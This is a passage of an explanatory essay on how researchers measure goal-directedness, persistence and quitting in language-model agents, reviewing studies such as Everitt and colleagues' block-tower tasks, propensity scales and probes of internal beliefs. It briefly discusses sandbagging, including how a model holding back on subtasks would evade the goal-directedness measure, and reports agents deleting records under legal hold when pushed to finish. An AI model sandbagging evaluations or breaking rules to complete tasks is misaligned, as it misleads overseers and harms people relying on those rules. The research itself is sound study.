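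Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and even they seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the difference was within the margin of error. Goal-directedness was distinct from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were still highly goal-directed on it because they built towers about as well in the full task as in the subtask of building a specified pair. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at that subtask but no better than the others at the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

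All eight models took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and remarked that it should probably take several readings of each. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more readings.

A model that takes fewer readings isn't always making too little effort. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. Height Estimation rewards an accurate estimate of a particular block's height, whereas the tower task only requires the model to find the two tallest blocks.

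With five blocks, an agent that measures each block once and stacks the two with the highest readings will build a stack that averages about 17.2 cm. Four readings of each block raise the average to about 17.4 cm, and perfect knowledge raises it to 17.5 cm. The extra 15 readings add only about 2 millimetres, so an agent with any reason to save effort might sensibly skip them. Everitt and colleagues reply that fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't.

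The same calculation helps explain why the scores are so high. In a forum post titled *GDM paper*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95 per cent and even GPT-4 scores over 70 per cent, which leaves little room to detect improvement in later models. An agent with near-perfect ability that measures each block only once will score about 0.9 on Information Gathering with three, four or five blocks. A much lower score therefore suggests a worse failure than taking only one reading per block, such as leaving some blocks unmeasured or stacking the wrong ones.

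The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks all involve stacking the same few blocks, and three of them share most of their subtasks, so some of the agreement may come from the similarity of the tasks. Everitt and colleagues also say that the measure needs testing on hundreds of tasks in many domains.

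### Encouraging and discouraging a model

If low GD reflects a lack of motivation, encouragement should raise it. Everitt and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task. Adding "Really go for it" to its instructions improved its towers, and telling it that nothing really mattered made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

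A larger study found that discouragement has a more reliable effect than encouragement. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a wide range of tasks with different opening statements. Calling a task meaningless or futile led to shorter answers, which another language model rated lower for effort and quality. Praise, promises of money and threats of punishment had mixed effects, though all three raised the models' self-reported motivation.

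The discouraging statements target different quantities in the simple model. The futility statement said that the task was probably too difficult for the AI model, which lowers *p*, while calling a task meaningless lowers *V*. Both reduced effort, as the simple model predicts. However, the futility statement also said that there was "no point in trying hard", which an AI model trained to follow instructions could read as a request not to try. Its shorter answers might then show obedience rather than a loss of motivation.

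### The falling tower

Everitt and colleagues also ran two tests that measure persistence directly, to check whether these tests ranked the models in the same order as GD. In the falling-tower test, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a preset height. The environment reports that strong winds caused the collapse and lets the model stop or start again. The model's score is the height it achieves.

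This order matched the GD order except for the Gemini models. The exception is large because three of the eight models are Gemini models, including one of the two with the highest GD.

The test also confounds wanting to finish with expecting to finish. In one published run, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, reasoning that in such wind a tower "may not be feasible". Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, but the model said it was determined and built all 15 on its second attempt. Rebuilding takes 28 actions, and the only evidence about whether the next tower will stand is the collapse and a message that the wind is making construction very difficult. An agent that believes the message has a low *p* and may reasonably quit. The height of the collapse could also matter, because a tower that falls at 11 blocks gives more reason to expect the next one to reach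 15 than a tower that falls at five.

The second test counts how many readings a model takes in Height Estimation before it submits an answer. Everitt and colleagues compare this to a progressive-ratio schedule, but here the work per reading stays the same and each reading improves the estimate less than the one before. After *n* readings, the standard error of the average is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. For an 8 cm block, the standard error is 0.8 cm after one reading, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after 16.

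Suppose an agent loses *v* for each unit of squared error in its answer and pays κ for each reading. Its expected total loss is

*v*σ²/*n* + κ*n*

which is smallest when

*n* = σ√(*v*/κ)

An agent that cares four times as much about accuracy will take only twice as many readings, as will one that cares no more than before but finds readings a quarter as costly. So the number of readings, like a quitting point, depends on value relative to cost.

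Ranking the models by their median number of readings gave nearly the same order as ranking them by GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched the GD ranking much less clearly. Some weaker models got stuck in loops, repeating the measuring command because they had just written it many times, and a few very long runs can distort a mean. Using the median is a sensible remedy, but the loops show that a language model can persist out of something like habit, as a rat might keep pressing a lever.

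Later work raises doubts about what counts of a model's actions can show. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied models that search for information and judge whether each result is useful, and found that they rarely used those judgements to decide when to stop. When the researchers gave one small model, Qwen3-8B, permission to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier regardless of what it had found. When they told models how many steps they had, the models tended to stop at that limit. If a model's decision to stop doesn't depend on what it learns, the number of searches it makes is weak evidence of how it weighs accuracy against effort.

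### When a model also holds back on the subtasks

GD depends on the assumption that models try their hardest on the subtasks, or at least harder than on the whole task. A model that holds back on both appears less able than it is, which makes its GD too high.

Suppose an agent could build towers averaging 17.5 cm but builds towers averaging 16.5 cm, so its true GD is 0.6. If it measures carelessly in the subtask, the simulation might predict that it can average only 17 cm, which raises its GD to 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it is as careless in the subtask as in the full task, the simulation predicts 16.5 cm and its GD is 1, so a model that never tries hard would score as fully goal-directed.

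Everitt and colleagues recognize that their method needs this assumption. They argue that small subtasks intuitively take less motivation than long tasks, and that the results support this, because models did worse when measuring was part of a larger task. This is good evidence that models held back less on the subtask, but they may still have held back somewhat. In the published runs of Height Estimation, models took between three and five readings, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped at five, although the instructions said that there was no limit.

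This bias is probably small in Information Gathering. Five accurate readings per block are enough to average about 17.4 cm, so stopping there would raise a true GD of 0.6 only to about 0.62. The bias could be larger in tasks where models list possible divisions of the blocks. Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways. The experimenters keep asking the model for another division until it says it is done, and treat the number listed as a measure of its ability. This subtask is itself a persistence test, so it has the same ambiguity that GD was meant to remove. A model that stops after eight divisions may be unable to think of more, or may not have tried.

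Some subtasks may also be less motivating than the whole. The tasks that models rated least motivating in Nahum and colleagues' study were repetitive, such as counting to a billion, and Height Estimation consists of repeating one command. These ratings are only weak evidence of how a model will behave, since they correlated at just 0.18 to 0.30 with the length of its answers. But Everitt and colleagues also accept that a model might find the larger task more motivating, and say they adjusted the prompts to make this less likely.

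The assumption matters most if anyone uses GD to catch *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Kwa suggests this use because an unexpectedly low GD could be a warning sign. It would work if the model sandbagged only on the full task. A model that also sandbagged on the subtasks would get a high GD and a low capability estimate, just like an honest but weak model.

### Lack of effort or lack of skill?

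A model can also have low GD, however hard it tries, if it is bad at combining the subtasks. The subtasks themselves don't test this ability. For example, a model may be able to measure and stack well but unable to infer that it should measure first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that open-source models generally struggled to recognize and combine simple skills they had seen in examples, even when the examples showed the reasoning step by step.

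Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts to check for this and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. On the other three tasks, the researchers had to add a hint before every model reliably understood that its first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best. They also tested whether the models were just worse with long texts, as language models often are. They took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, then asked for the final tower. The models generally did better this way than when they tackled the whole task alone, so text length can't be the main explanation. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations in some conditions.

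This control doesn't separate effort from planning, though. Guiding a model through the subtasks makes it measure each block properly, but also tells it what to do next. A model that had the goal of building a tall tower but was poor at planning would improve just as much as one that hadn't been trying.

Deciding when to stop measuring may also be a skill. *CaRT* (2025) trains models to recognize when they have enough information to act. Height Estimation partly controls for this skill, because the model has to decide when to stop there too. But judging whether an estimate of one height is good enough is different from judging whether five estimates are good enough to pick the two tallest blocks.

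Some failures look like mistakes. In one Plan and Execute run, the model correctly concluded that the tallest of three blocks should stand alone, then stacked it on another block and reported that it had finished. If a model makes more mistakes like this in a long task than in a short one, its GD falls, although nothing suggests that its goal was weaker. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite the GD measure but still list capability as a confounder of behavioural tests, and they also look for evidence of goals inside the model.

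### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

A model may have goals besides the one in its instructions. Developers often train models to be helpful and harmless, and may also train them to keep answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues note that a trained preference for finishing promptly could conflict directly with measuring blocks precisely. They compare it to an animal's background goal of saving energy. In the simple model, such a preference adds to κ or acts as an opportunity cost. GD measures only how far the model pursues the stated goal, so it can't distinguish a model that is indifferent to tall towers from one that wants them but has learned to be brief.

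*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), a small study, suggests that this preference can be strong. When asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words. It wrote 988 when it was also told to be as exhaustive as possible and run with a setting that makes its output more random. So it could write an essay of about the requested length, but didn't by default. Ma and Liu suggest that training for conciseness may be one cause.

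The stated goal can also be ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from a more detailed version, such as winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, a model that measures each block once may be pursuing "the tallest tower" half-heartedly or be fully committed to "a tall tower without too much fuss". They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal description of an agent fits its behaviour. The problem is less severe for a tester who specifies the goal and the return in advance, as Everitt and colleagues did. The score then has a definite meaning, though it may not describe the model's own goal.

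All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because they often made up the environment's replies. Many newer models let the user choose how much effort they put in. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, on tasks agents solved at every effort setting, they used far more computation at higher settings, although the lower ones were sufficient. According to motivational intensity theory, people put in only the effort a task needs, but these agents put in more when the user chose a higher setting. A GD score for such a model therefore applies to only one setting, and a tester has to use that setting for both the subtasks and the full task. Otherwise, a model set to low effort on the full task and high effort on the subtasks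 would look unmotivated because of the tester's choice.

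## Can a test keep differences in capability from mattering?

Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score is only as accurate as its estimate of a model's ability. A tester can avoid needing that estimate by comparing behavior in equally difficult situations, by judging an agent's actions against its beliefs, or by using tasks so easy that ability doesn't limit any agent's performance.

### Equally difficult versions of a task

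If an agent does better on one of two equally difficult tasks, its ability can't explain the difference. Arghal and colleagues used this idea to study how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigated grids to reach a goal. The model received the whole grid as text, including its own position, and moved one step at a time up, down, left or right. Because nothing was hidden, the researchers could calculate the shortest routes and check whether each step lay on one. They generated ten random grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each.

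The model made more mistakes in harder grids. About 97 per cent of its steps were optimal in the smallest grids (7 by 7 cells) and 79 per cent in the largest (15 by 15). All of its steps were optimal in open grids, compared with 67 per cent in the densest mazes. The goal and the instructions were the same throughout, so the obvious explanation is difficulty.

Arghal and colleagues then changed each grid in four ways, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (swapping rows and columns), or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the size of the grid, the density of its walls or the length of the shortest route. Across 300 pairs of grids, none significantly changed the model's accuracy or how often it reached the goal. The researchers conclude that the model's behaviour depends on what matters for the task and not on incidental features of the layout.

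The test may not have been able to detect such a dependence, though. Suppose the model were bad at moving up and good at moving right. Rotating a grid clockwise would help when it moved the goal from above the model to its right, but hurt when it moved the goal from the model's left to above it. If the random grids put the goal in every direction equally often, these effects would cancel out on average.

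Sorting the tasks by direction before comparing them avoids this problem. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), researchers chose grid puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects, rotated each one, and compared all the horizontal versions with all the vertical ones. GPT did significantly worse on the vertical versions, in which the parts of an object are not next to each other in the text. Similarly, *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports that models doing word searches were best at finding words written from left to right and worst at finding words written from bottom to top. Two tasks with the same geometry can differ in difficulty for a system that reads a grid line by line, so a tester needs evidence that they are equally hard for the agent being tested.

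Even if an agent performed equally well on both versions, that wouldn't show it has the goal, since an agent that moved at random would do equally badly in a maze and its mirror image. To learn about goals, the tester has to keep the difficulty the same and change what the agent can get. Arghal and colleagues came close to this with grids that had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, which suggests the key attracted it, but they don't report how often it took the same route when there was no key.

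*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows that comparisons can mislead when task difficulty varies. It examines benchmarks on which the same AI agent attempted the same task several times. It measures predictions by their AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing. A predictor based only on each task's difficulty, with no information about the current run, scored up to 0.945 across all tasks. Among runs of the same task, it did no better than guessing, and monitors that used the early part of each run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Similarly, quitting rates combined across easy and hard tasks may reflect the tasks more than the agents.

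### Sensible steps on a wrong map

Suppose the goal is three cells to an agent's right and the agent steps left. If the agent believes the goal is on its left, it did what an agent that wanted to get there would do. An agent that didn't care about the goal would have no reason to step towards either the goal's real position or its believed one, so over many steps it should move towards each no more often than chance would predict.

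To find out how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a fact from the activity inside a model. Their best probe used the activity at the end of the prompt to predict what was in each cell, and it was right for around 70 per cent of cells. It was poor at locating walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average. The researchers then worked out the best steps on this decoded map.

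On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were optimal on the decoded map, including 58 per cent of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

However, the model's steps fitted the real grid even better, at 87 per cent. If the decoded map were what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, its steps should have fitted the decoded map better. At the rates reported for the largest grids, the decoded map accounts for about 128 of the 213 mistakes in every 1,000 steps, but makes about 131 of the 787 correct steps look wrong. So the probe seems to make errors that the model doesn't.

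Arghal and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from having to pick a single position for the model and another for the goal when the decoded map is blurred. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid did. But if a step counts as sensible whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten steps from its internal activity at one moment. Using activity from just after the model finished reasoning, the decoder got the first step right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five steps right 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. So the model's internal activity contains some information about where it will go next. That information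 needn't be a plan, because a decoder could also beat random guessing from the rough direction of the goal alone.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) calls what its probes read out an "internal belief", but stresses that the model may not act on it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's next step in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once did change the next step, at some positions in the text. The probes may therefore be reading a copy of the information that doesn't control what the model does.

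In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for a bad step. The model may be wrong about where things are, prefer the wrong outcome, or have the right information and fail to act on it. They estimated beliefs with probes and values from the model's own choices, then calculated how much less value each step had than the best step given those beliefs. This gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probes located the model less accurately after it had reasoned. The gap is a rough measure, because the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of new steps even after reasoning.

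Three of the paper's examples are a problem for any test that judges actions against beliefs. In these examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then tried to go that way. By the test's standard, it acted as if it didn't care about the goal, but it may just have failed to use what it knew when choosing a move. Such a test can distinguish indifference from ignorance, but not from this kind of failure.

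The model's written reasoning had more effect on its choices. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of the reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the step that went with that reasoning, and 13 to 17 per cent to the step it had originally chosen.

### Tasks that every agent can do

If a task is easy enough, failing it reveals something about an agent's *propensities*, or what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. In February 2026, Daniel Romero-Alvarado and colleagues proposed a way to measure propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. It extends *item response theory*, which designers of school exams use to measure ability. In the usual model, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is

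σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The curve is S-shaped and never falls as ability increases.

More of a propensity can hurt. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band, from *b*₁ to *b*₂, and multiply two of these curves:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) × σ(*a*(*b*₂ − θ))

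Now θ is the strength of the propensity. The first factor is small if θ is well below the band, and the second is small if θ is well above it. The published version also rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1 no matter how narrow the band is.

Suppose an agent is asked to download two files before a deadline. The server usually delivers the first after about five attempts. Someone has deleted the second, so the agent has to stop and report that it is missing. Both jobs are easy, but an agent that gives up too soon won't get the first file, and one that never gives up will miss the deadline. On a persistence scale from −3 to 3, let the band run from −1 to 2, and let *a* be 2.

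| Persistence, θ | Chance of getting the first file | Chance of stopping in time for the second | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The least and most persistent agents fail equally often, so a tester who sees only the final result can't tell them apart. A task with only the first file would separate them, because their chances of success would be 0.12 and 1.00. But the second curve disappears there, and the formula becomes the same as the one for ability. When extra persistence can never hurt, a success rate alone can't show whether an agent is persistent or just able.

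Tasks where too much persistence causes failure are easy to find. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave AI agents three jobs that they couldn't finish without breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, and could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. The right response was to stop and report the problem. Across four models, agents broke the rules in 29 per cent of runs normally and 58 per cent when the researchers told them not to leave the task unfinished and sent further prompts whenever they tried to stop. These agents may have been obeying the instruction rather than pursuing the goal more strongly, but persisting made them fail in either case.

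### What the propensity scores predict

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues produced about 350 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. In one question, a researcher can take a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75 per cent chance of $515. Another language model, GPT-4.1, estimated the band for each question. When the team instructed 12 models to adopt each propensity to different degrees, the measured propensities usually followed the instructions closely.

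They then tested whether propensities help predict results on other tasks. They took 360 questions about short texts, half of them unanswerable from the text. They trained a statistical model to predict which questions each language model would get right. The basic version used 18 ratings of the abilities and knowledge that each question required. Adding the question's band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.69 for language models that had been told to have no particular tendency.

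They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities. When the statistical model predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, adding the bands raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 language models. When it had trained on questions from all six benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and was not statistically significant.

These results don't show that a tendency measured on easy questions predicts behaviour on hard ones, because the statistical model never received the language models' propensity scores from the easy questions. Its extra information was the band of each new question.

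There is also no persistence scale yet. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method in October to 28 propensities and 8,376 questions, but persistence isn't among them. The nearest are:

- conscientiousness
- need for achievement, the tendency to seek excellence in one's own work
- achievement as a value, the tendency to treat socially recognized success as important
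- intrinsic motivation, or doing something for its own sake
- temporal discounting, or how much less a reward is worth when it comes later.

Each of these could affect how long an agent keeps going, but none is the same as persistence. An agent that doesn't mind waiting for rewards might still drop a task as soon as it gets difficult. Every question in the battery also has a band that extends to one end of the scale, so each is meant to detect either too much of a propensity or too little. The two-file task would be a new kind of question for the battery.

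### From easy tasks to hard ones

In the simple model of quitting, an easy task brings *p* close to 1 for every agent. Agents A and B, which value the goal equally but differ in ability, would then both quit after 10 units of work, which removes B's false negative. Agent D would still quit after 3.3 units because work costs it more. It would still look less interested than agent C, which quits after 4 units but values the goal less than half as much as D does.

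The same change makes easy tasks poor at predicting persistence on hard ones. A and B look identical on the easy task, but on the original, harder task, A does 9 units of work and B does 3. To predict that difference, a tester would need to know how much each agent's chances of success fall as the task gets harder, which depends on its capability.

A persistence test also has to last long enough for some agents to quit, and a long task may not stay easy. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by describing a long effort instead of requiring one, but they measure what a model says it would do. Romero and colleagues used only models that answer questions, and recommend studying propensities in agents next.

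Existing evidence gives reasons for caution. Lee and colleagues found that their persistence prompts improved results on a standard test of ability, so a tester who used only solvable tasks would have missed the rule-breaking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, in which the model should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model got both right in only 59.5 per cent of pairs, and a model's ability to solve tasks didn't predict how well it knew when to hold back.

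Ability also affects what an agent gains from persisting. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B was about as reluctant as people to abandon a goal but completed fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse ones after giving up. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their grids, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. A tester who had watched GPT-OSS-20B walk straight to the goal in an open grid could easily conclude from this behavior that it had lost interest.

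## Does low persistence in a weak AI agent predict low persistence in a stronger one?

Testers often want to use current AI agents to predict how more capable ones will behave. If a model gives up at an obstacle because it cares little about the goal, it is reasonable to expect a successor that cares just as little to give up there too. But if the model gives up because it would probably fail, a successor with a better chance of success might keep going.

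Suppose a detour has 20 steps, and an agent reaches the goal only if every step succeeds. The goal is worth 10 to the agent and the detour costs 5, or 0.25 per step. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of finishing (0.9^20). It expects to gain 1.2 at a cost of 5, so it should quit. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance and expects to gain 8.2, so it should continue, even though it values the goal no more than the weaker agent does. These conclusions hold even if the agents can stop at their first mistake, because the weaker agent's expected cost would still be about 2.2, which exceeds its expected gain of 1.2.

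The weaker agent should take the detour only if it values the goal at more than 41, while the stronger one should take it if it values the goal at more than 6.1. So if both judge their chances correctly, the weaker agent's quitting shows only that it values the goal at less than 41, which rules out very little.

Reliability also determines how long a detour each agent should accept, if the goal is still worth 10 and each step still costs 0.25.

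| Reliability per step | Length at which the chance of finishing is 50% | Longest detour worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 29 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 38 steps |

Cutting errors from one step in ten to one in a hundred makes the longest worthwhile detour more than twice as long. Cutting them tenfold again adds only nine steps, because the agent now rarely fails and is limited by the effort the detour takes. Even an agent that never fails gains nothing from a 40-step detour, which takes as much effort as the goal is worth. An agent's quitting point is therefore a much better guide to its successor's if the agent is already reliable.

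### Small differences in reliability

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how long language models can do a simple task without making a mistake. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the plan and all the information it needed, so it could fail only by carrying out the steps wrongly.

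Without reasoning first, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Models that could reason in writing did far better. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally reliable, these figures would imply accuracies per step of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent. GPT-5's limit was 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their implied accuracies per step differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which would be hard to notice on a short task.

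Steps are not always equally reliable, though. The researchers edited conversation histories to include more wrong answers from the model. The more errors they included, the worse most models did at turn 100, even very large ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes has good reason to quit after a few, because its chance of success has fallen. A model that can recover has less reason to quit, even if it values the goal no more.

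This experiment measured how far the models could get, so it supports the part of the argument about success probability. It doesn't show that models choose to quit when that probability is low.

### When a stronger agent should quit sooner

Greater capability can also make quitting the better choice. Suppose the agent in the 20-step example could instead do a harder job that takes 30 steps, with the same cost per step and a reward of 15.

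| Reliability per step | Expected net gain from the detour | Expected net gain from the harder job | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −3.8 | −6.9 | Do neither |
| 97% | 0.4 | −1.5 | Take the detour |
| 99% | 3.2 | 3.6 | Do the harder job |

A tester who watched only the detour would see persistence appear and then disappear as capability rose, even though all three agents value the original goal at 10. The most capable agent gives up the detour because it has a better option.

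A stronger agent may also realize sooner that a task is hopeless. If the detour ends at a locked gate, an agent that works this out after two steps wastes 0.5, while one that finds out only on reaching the gate wastes 5.

Language models seem to contain some of the information they would need to predict their own failures. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on the internal activity of three small models to predict whether the models would fail at a crafting game or an online shopping task. In the first round, predictions based on a model's visible behaviour were barely better than guessing, but the probes were already useful in most cases. The researchers then simulated stopping any run that a probe rated likely to fail. In the best case, this cut the text generated by 60 per cent while letting about 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded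 finish.

The probes may mostly have detected how hard each task was, but an agent needs that information to decide whether to continue. The agents in these experiments kept going anyway. A successor that used the same information would abandon more tasks early, even if its goals were the same.

### Less thought for the hardest puzzles

The best-known evidence that AI models give up comes from puzzles. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers measure its length in *tokens*, which are words and word fragments. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least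 2^*n* − 1 moves.

The models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly well below their length limits. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Motivational intensity theory predicts the same pattern in people, whose effort rises with difficulty and then falls, so the models may have been giving up.

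Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the puzzles were partly to blame. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". A full list for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten per move. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves instead, several models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have been able to write the program without being able to carry out the moves themselves. But the result shows how much a shorter method can change what a model will finish.

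Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs made up of an actor and an agent have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. A model that stopped early on one of these puzzles was right to do so, but the test counted it as a failure.

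Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, and replied that length limits could not explain the remaining failures. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take only 127 or 255 moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

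This is a good reply to the claim about length, but it also weakens the case that the models had given up, because a wrong move early in a long list suggests limited ability rather than a decision to stop. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse in a version of the Tower of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels, and showed that accumulated small random errors could explain it. Much the same process makes the weaker agent fail in the 20-step example.

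Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at about eight disks, and it also used fewer tokens per request. They interpret the drop as the model recognizing that the task is beyond it. The average may also have fallen because failed runs ended before reaching the stages that needed the most thought.

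Two copies of the model working together did worse but still used many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without ever finishing. The same model could therefore seem ready or unwilling to quit, depending on the set-up. In River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it used the most tokens on the ones it found hardest. It easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four.

Later studies show fewer signs of giving up. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models used about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest, even though GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84 to 6 per cent. *GIM* (2026) found that nearly every model used more tokens on harder questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked whether models abandoned hard problems early, and found that GPT-5 used 86 per cent more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones.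 This could be because wrong answers are probably more common on hard questions, but one wouldn't expect the same pattern from a model that quits early.

A model can also keep going for too long. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra had to decide whether a set of constraints could all hold at once. On 28 problems where they couldn't, the model ran to its limit of 16,384 tokens every time and got only one right, although a conventional solver can solve these problems easily. So capable models don't reliably recognize when a search is hopeless. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of persistence, because a model that finds a shorter method uses fewer tokens without giving up.

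### People and models with the same choice

A game in which the best time to quit can be calculated gives clearer evidence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* adapted such a game from an experiment with people. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal, and scores one point per full net. On every turn, the game offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish. Taking the same kind again adds to the net, but switching kinds empties it first. The offers sometimes change suddenly, making it better to switch even though the player loses what is already in the net.

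The researchers estimated how much better switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or carry on. For a perfect player, this *indifference point* is 0. A positive number means the player sticks with a goal too long, and a negative number means it switches too soon.

| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
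| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

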